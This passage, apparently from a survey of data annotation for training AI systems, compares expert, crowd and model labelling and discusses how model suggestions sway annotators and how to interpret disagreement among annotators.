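| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without models | 81% | 76% |
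| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

Model assistance helped much more on objective questions, where there are facts to check, than on subjective ones. But the comparison favours the combined methods, because the original annotators had also used models and search engines. If a chatbot misled them, a method that consulted a similar chatbot could make the same mistake and match their answer. The retrieved examples probably came from the same collection, so the models could have learned these annotators' habits from them along with the right answers.

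A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring how well the resulting reward models perform on other tests. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of data under different conditions:

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a model's notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
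| Also search engines, chatbots and other tools | 74.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before relabelling differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 points could easily come from differences between the sets. The gain of 3.2 points with tools is too large to explain this way, but some of it may still reflect the tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that most of the tests' labels come from automatic methods, which could favour annotators who rely on models.

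This is good evidence that a non-expert's judgement depends heavily on working conditions. The researchers consider models more reliable than their own annotators for mathematics and code, because few people are experts in all of it. However, they didn't hire specialists for comparison, so the study doesn't show how close a non-expert with good tools comes to an expert.

### Experts who revise existing markings

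Professional translators can also benefit from a starting point. For *MQM Re-Annotation*, three professionals each marked the errors in news translations from WMT's 2023 campaign. One of them then revised their own markings, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised markings from automatic systems, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Nobody told them where the markings had come from. For English to German, they made these changes, as percentages of the original number of errors:

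| Change | Own markings | Another translator's | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| Altered | 6% | 12% | 28% |
| Kept | 83% | 67% | 48% |
| Added | 41% | 55% | 202% |

Translators rarely changed their minds about errors they had marked themselves, but they found many they had missed. Revision also raised agreement between different translators on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another, from about 57% to 65% for English to German and from 53% to 57% for Chinese to English. The markings compared came from separate people, so copying alone can't explain the agreement. But each set had been through two rounds of human work instead of one, so extra time probably explains part of the gain.

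Automatic markings are a better test of whether a model helps, because they need only one round of human work. Translators who started from them generally agreed more closely with the revised human markings than those who started from scratch. They also took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. Translators working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems, so even incomplete suggestions can apparently help if the person checking them keeps looking for more.

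The researchers planted false major-error markings on one or two words at a time to see whether translators trusted existing markings too much. For Chinese to English, the translators deleted 82% of the false markings and left 13% unchanged. For English to German, they deleted 71% and left 25% unchanged. A few translators accounted for a large share of the unchanged markings. One English–German translator kept 79% of the false markings, while the median was under 14%. A developer could use planted markings to find such reviewers before relying on their corrections.

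### When the suggestion becomes the answer

Crowd workers may be more easily influenced. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five workers labelled each excerpt, choosing from a list of themes such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some workers saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested.

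When the workers did not see GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority of them chose only 40% of those labels. When they did see them, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the website displayed the suggestions. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. With the suggestions, the workers reported more confidence and understanding but took longer on average, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions.

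The change affected what a researcher would conclude from the data. Workers without suggestions found only 4 excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw suggestions found 19. The change also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. If a developer tested a model against labels influenced by its own suggestions, the score would partly reflect that influence.

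It isn't clear whether the labels got worse. The themes are open to interpretation, and some suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues also didn't test experts. The contrast with the translators, who deleted or altered about half of the automatic markings, may therefore come from the task rather than from expertise, because a false translation error is easier to disprove than a doubtful theme.

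In training data, a model's suggestions make annotators' errors less independent. Suppose five annotators working independently are each right 70% of the time, so their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Now suppose they all see a model's suggestion, and each accepts it without thinking half the time and otherwise judges independently. Each annotator's accuracy rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% when the model is right and falls to 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% when it is wrong.

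| Model's suggestion | One annotator right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% |
| Correct | 85% | 97% |
| Wrong | 35% | 24% |

These suggestions improve the majority's overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 82% of the time. Even then, most groups will endorse the model's mistakes. Annotators who examine the suggestions will do better, but a developer can't tell from their agreement alone how carefully they looked. It is safer to have some people label a sample without suggestions and test the model only against those labels.

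### Can a model replace a specialist?

If annotators mostly accept a model's suggestions, a developer might as well use the model alone, provided it is accurate enough. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models' accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice items from finance, law and biomedicine. The models received the same written guidelines as the experts who made the original labels.

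Gemini 2.0 Flash did best among the models without extended reasoning, matching the experts on 68.7% of items. Taking a majority vote over five attempts raised this only to 68.9%. Results varied widely between tasks, even within a subject. The same model scored 86.5% on one legal task and 47% on the other. Asking models to reason step by step lowered their average scores. Two dedicated reasoning models did slightly better, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

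Letting three models discuss their answers improved accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when another model had the right one. GPT-4o and Gemini changed theirs more readily but sometimes gave up correct answers. Agreement among the models became nearly perfect by the end of the discussion, but many answers were still wrong.

The models fell well short of the experts' agreed labels, but an individual expert would also differ from those labels sometimes. Tseng and colleagues didn't measure how often, and they didn't test crowd workers, so a developer can't tell from their study whether a model or a non-expert would do better. The models they tested also date from 2024 and early 2025. In the 2026 English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues, newer models came close to or exceeded an individual expert at marking translation errors, for a small fraction of the cost.

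### What people still have to provide

The Skywork experiments suggest that human labels are still valuable even when models do most of the labelling. Using language models alone to filter new training data improved the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human labelling improved it by 2.3. The language models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might narrow this gap, though testing that would still require trustworthy labels.

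These checks have to include outputs from the trained system, because training can make a rare error common. If 1% of outputs contain a type of error that leads the model judge to overrate them, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But one or two such errors might not seem alarming, so a sample taken only before training could still be falsely reassuring. Non-experts can do part of the checking, such as spotting answers that are in the wrong language or never end, which leaves experts to look for errors that take subject knowledge to find.

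Some kinds of information have to come from users. In the Skywork comparison, models alone were 6 percentage points behind unaided people on objective questions but 13 points behind on subjective ones. A better judge might close some of that gap, but it can't know an unstated need that only emerges in the user's next message. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as formatting. When they first had a model write down what each preference was based on, the labels improved and the conflicts became easier to avoid. They describe this as an early finding, but it suggests that developers should record what a user wanted along with which answer the user chose.

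## Whose judgement should count when experts disagree or readers want something else?

Comparisons between experts and non-experts usually treat the expert's answer as correct. That makes sense when a translation reverses the meaning of its source, because anyone who knows both languages can confirm the mistake. But experts often disagree with each other, as eBay's bilingual annotators did (kappa 0.12), and their expertise doesn't give them the authority to decide some questions about a text.

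### How far do experts agree?

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had people and language models apply the same written rules to texts from 14 political science studies. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. The main human annotators were the three researchers themselves, all doctoral students in political science. For two of the studies, they also recruited five specialists with doctorates. Each specialist labelled the ten texts on which 13 language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

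The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same answer:

| Group | Texts where models agreed | Texts where models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The way the researchers chose the texts meant that the models' agreement had to fall, but the specialists' agreement didn't have to. If chance agreement is 50%, a rate of 60% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.2. The specialists agreed no more often than the students, so their extra knowledge apparently didn't resolve whatever made these texts difficult. However, the result comes from five specialists and 40 texts, half of which the researchers picked for being contested, so it doesn't show how often experts disagree about ordinary texts.

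Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts from language research and the IT industry who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts re-scored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. All three percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so the number of re-scored cases may have been very small.

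Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. The best method for each expert exactly matched only 23% to 46% of the scores. One method edited the model's parameters using a few examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the criteria the experts said they used lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, or that they rationalised their scores when they wrote down their criteria afterwards.

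Some of the model's errors may have a simpler cause. It matched only 4% of the innovativeness scores, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than 25 points. It was probably using a different part of the scale from the experts, as a harsh or lenient rater does. If so, these errors are weak evidence of how subtle the experts' judgement was.

Experts can be very consistent when the rules leave little room for choice. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a specialist analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which the same phrases recur. When a phrase came up again weeks or months later, the specialist made the same decision at least 99% of the time. A second specialist might have made different decisions.

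### When expertise gets in the way

An expert's knowledge can also lead to the wrong label. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) compared how medical experts and crowd workers labelled the relation between two terms in a sentence. One sentence was about the first physician to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts marked haemophilia as the cause of the joint disease, which is true but can't be learned from the sentence. The crowd workers read more literally and marked no relation, which is the more useful answer for training a program to extract only what a text states.

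The experts agreed with each other on 30% of the sentences. Aroyo and Welty report an average accuracy of 81% for the crowd and 79% for the experts, and conclude that it is a myth that experts annotate better. But the crowd's lead comes from one vague relation, "associated with", on which the crowd scored 87% and the experts 31%. Across the other eleven relations, the experts averaged 84% and the crowd 80%. The crowd also had the advantage of 30 workers per sentence.

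The stronger argument for lay judgement is that developers sometimes want to know how lay people judge something. Aroyo and Welty cite a video-tagging game in which only 14% of lay users' tags appeared in professional cataloguers' vocabulary. A museum project found the same overlap between visitors' tags and the official documentation. A search engine trained only on the professionals' terms would be much less helpful to the public, however accurate those terms were.

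### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne argues that developers should decide what role annotators have before deciding whom to hire. Annotators may apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority.

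The difference matters even for a single product title. In one, eBay's system called a bicycle lock a "cerradura", or door lock. Whether that word is accurate is a question of fact, so the developer should ask a translator. If two translators disagree, one has probably missed something, and the developer can ask them to check the source and the product, or get a third opinion.

Whether the title is useful depends on the shoppers. Suppose 70% of the site's Spanish-speaking shoppers would search for a "candado" and 30% for an "antirrobo". Neither group is mistaken, even if a translator prefers one word. The developer needs a representative sample of shoppers and should record the proportions, because a majority vote would discard the word that 30% of them use. Removing shoppers who disagree with the translator or with each other would distort the proportions the developer is trying to measure.

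The seller has the authority to decide the tone because it is their listing, even though a translator may find exclamation marks vulgar and buyers may be indifferent. People hired to check the tone of thousands of titles are standing in for the seller. The seller should choose people who share their taste, test them on titles the seller has already judged, and overrule them when they differ. Coyne makes a similar argument about a chatbot's tone, which companies are mostly entitled to choose.

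Coyne would give annotators authority over questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. For this, the annotators would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, somewhat like a jury, and the company would have to agree to follow their decision. Workers who happen to sign up on a crowdsourcing platform aren't such a sample.

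Developers cause problems when they mix these roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they hired annotators partly for agreeing with their judgements. But they also told annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose standards to apply. One annotator might have followed company policy, another their own conscience and another their idea of public opinion. Coyne thinks this kind of confusion may partly explain why annotators agree so little. A company would also mislead people if it claimed that its model reflects the public's values after removing annotators who disagreed with its staff.

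Coyne recommends collecting judgements of each quality separately, from annotators suited to judging it. Someone still has to decide how much each quality should count. If the most accurate title isn't the one most buyers would find, neither the translator nor the buyers can settle the trade-off by answering their own question. Coyne acknowledges that developers would also have to choose who makes that decision.

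### Disagreement as information

Annotators' disagreements can show which examples are unclear. All of Aroyo and Welty's annotators agreed that a sentence about antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". They split on a sentence about how, when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. That sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it. A developer who kept the votes could give the clear sentence more weight in training. Collecting enough votes is expensive, because the vote proportions became stable only with about 15 to 20 workers per sentence.

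*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and which concluded that noise alone couldn't explain it. Persistence by itself is weak evidence for that conclusion, because if everyone answers wrongly one time in five, about a fifth of the ratings will be wrong however many a developer collects. Disagreement concentrated on certain items, as it was among the political science specialists, is stronger evidence.

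Majority labels can also be inconsistent. Two posts may contain the same insult, but only one may count as hate speech because different people happened to label them. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried to avoid this by predicting each annotator's label separately. Their model has a shared network that processes the text and a small output layer for each annotator. They trained it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators.

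Taking the majority of these predictions gave an F1 score of 59.5 against the annotators' majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. Training took only about 9% longer. For emotions in Reddit posts, the new model did better on two of six emotions, or four after the researchers excluded annotators with few labels, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

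The separate predictions were more useful for finding likely mistakes. Davani and colleagues measured disagreement by multiplying the share of predicted "yes" labels by the share of "no" labels, which gives 0 for a unanimous prediction and 0.25 for an even split. On the Gab posts, this measure averaged 0.05 when the model's majority prediction was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. A website could send posts with high values to a human moderator.

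A majority vote can also exclude the people who know most about the question. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that majority voting often obscures the opinion of the group that a statement targets. If only one annotator in five belongs to that group and recognises a coded insult, the other four will outvote them, just as crowd workers can outvote a translator who notices a mistranslation that reads fluently. In both cases, the minority label is worth keeping because the person who gave it may know something the others don't.

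### Disagreement as error

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) go further and call it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise, which is too strong as a general rule. In the political science study, the specialists agreed on 93% of the texts that were easy for them, while crowd workers agreed on only 60% of those texts. Both groups had the same texts and instructions, so the crowd workers' disagreement must have come mostly from inattention or lack of skill. However, across all 14 tasks, crowd workers disagreed more about texts that also divided the doctoral students, so their labels contained some information about ambiguity as well as errors.

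Poor instructions can also make annotators seem to disagree deeply about what a text means. One task asked whether advice to a US president during a Cold War crisis discussed the adversary's domestic politics. After Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for borderline cases, Krippendorff's alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Without the revision, the low agreement could easily have been attributed to irreducible ambiguity in the texts.

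Aroyo and Welty object that detailed rules can also force people to give answers they don't believe. They describe guidelines that required annotators to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington because a sentence mentioned her getting away from it. Higher agreement under new rules is therefore an improvement only if those rules better match what the developer wants to measure.

A single annotator can lower agreement by using a different threshold for applying a label. In a study of stigma in online comments about mental health, *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39% in a round that included a new annotator, who marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%. At those rates, the newcomer could agree with them on at most 63% and 58% of items, respectively. But the rates don't show whether the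 newcomer had misread the instructions or had noticed stigma that the others missed. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) doesn't infer a cause from low agreement alone, and recommends keeping every annotator's original labels so that researchers can investigate.

### How can a developer tell them apart?

Asking people to judge the same items again helps to separate passing errors from lasting differences. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators scored images and some repeated the task five months later. Their scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier scores and about 0.67 with other people's. Dividing one by the other gives a rough estimate of how closely different people would agree if each were perfectly consistent:

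$$r_{\text{consistent}}\approx\frac{r_{\text{between people}}}{r_{\text{same person}}}=\frac{0.67}{0.79}\approx0.85$$

Inconsistency explains about half of the shortfall from perfect agreement, and the rest seems to reflect lasting differences between people. The same calculation for the students who judged TED translations gives 0.28/0.40 = 0.70 for the standardised ratings and 0.24/0.51 = 0.47 for the pairwise choices. This suggests that lasting differences of opinion were greater among the students who compared translations. But students may have remembered some earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent and exaggerate the lasting differences.

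Consistent annotators can still be wrong, so it helps to ask for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. They later judged whether their own and other people's explanations made sense. For one item, they had given one explanation for "follows", two for "neither" and one for "contradicts". Only the explanations for "neither" still convinced the people who had written them, so the study counted the other two labels as errors. If annotators had stood by their explanations for different labels, the study would have treated the disagreement as real.

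Explanations take extra time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 items and another 15 hours reviewing them. The method also depends on people recognising their own mistakes. Someone who doesn't know that a "cerradura" is for doors would probably defend the translation just as sincerely when reviewing it.

Questions with known answers can reveal which raters lack the knowledge to judge accuracy. For example, a developer could include a product title that mistranslates "battery included" as "sin batería" ("without battery"). A rater who accepts it shouldn't judge accuracy, but may still be a good judge of which title a shopper would click. The test doesn't work for preferences, because there is no correct answer that would justify excluding anyone.

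Repeated questions and questions with known answers are more informative together:

| Gives the same answer again | Passes questions with known answers | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Carelessness or guessing | Discard the labels |
| No | Yes | A close or vague question | Clarify it, or average several answers |
| Yes | No | Missing knowledge or misread instructions | Explain and retest, and don't use the labels for facts |
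| Yes | Yes | A different standard, or real ambiguity | Ask for reasons and keep the labels separate |

When known answers aren't available, Aroyo and Welty compare annotators with each other. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalized for an ambiguous item. They then flag people who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other annotator. This protects annotators who share a minority view, but not an expert who is alone in theirs.

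Some items will remain ambiguous, and for these Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range of possible results. If 50 of 100 translated titles are clearly accurate, 30 are clearly wrong and 20 could reasonably be judged either way, the share of accurate titles is between 50% and 70%.

A reward model can also learn from a divided vote, but the right score gap depends on why the vote is divided. If 60% of buyers vote for one title because 60% prefer it, the gap should be about 0.41. If 30% of the votes were flipped at random, a 60% vote means that 75% prefer it, and the gap should be about 1.10.
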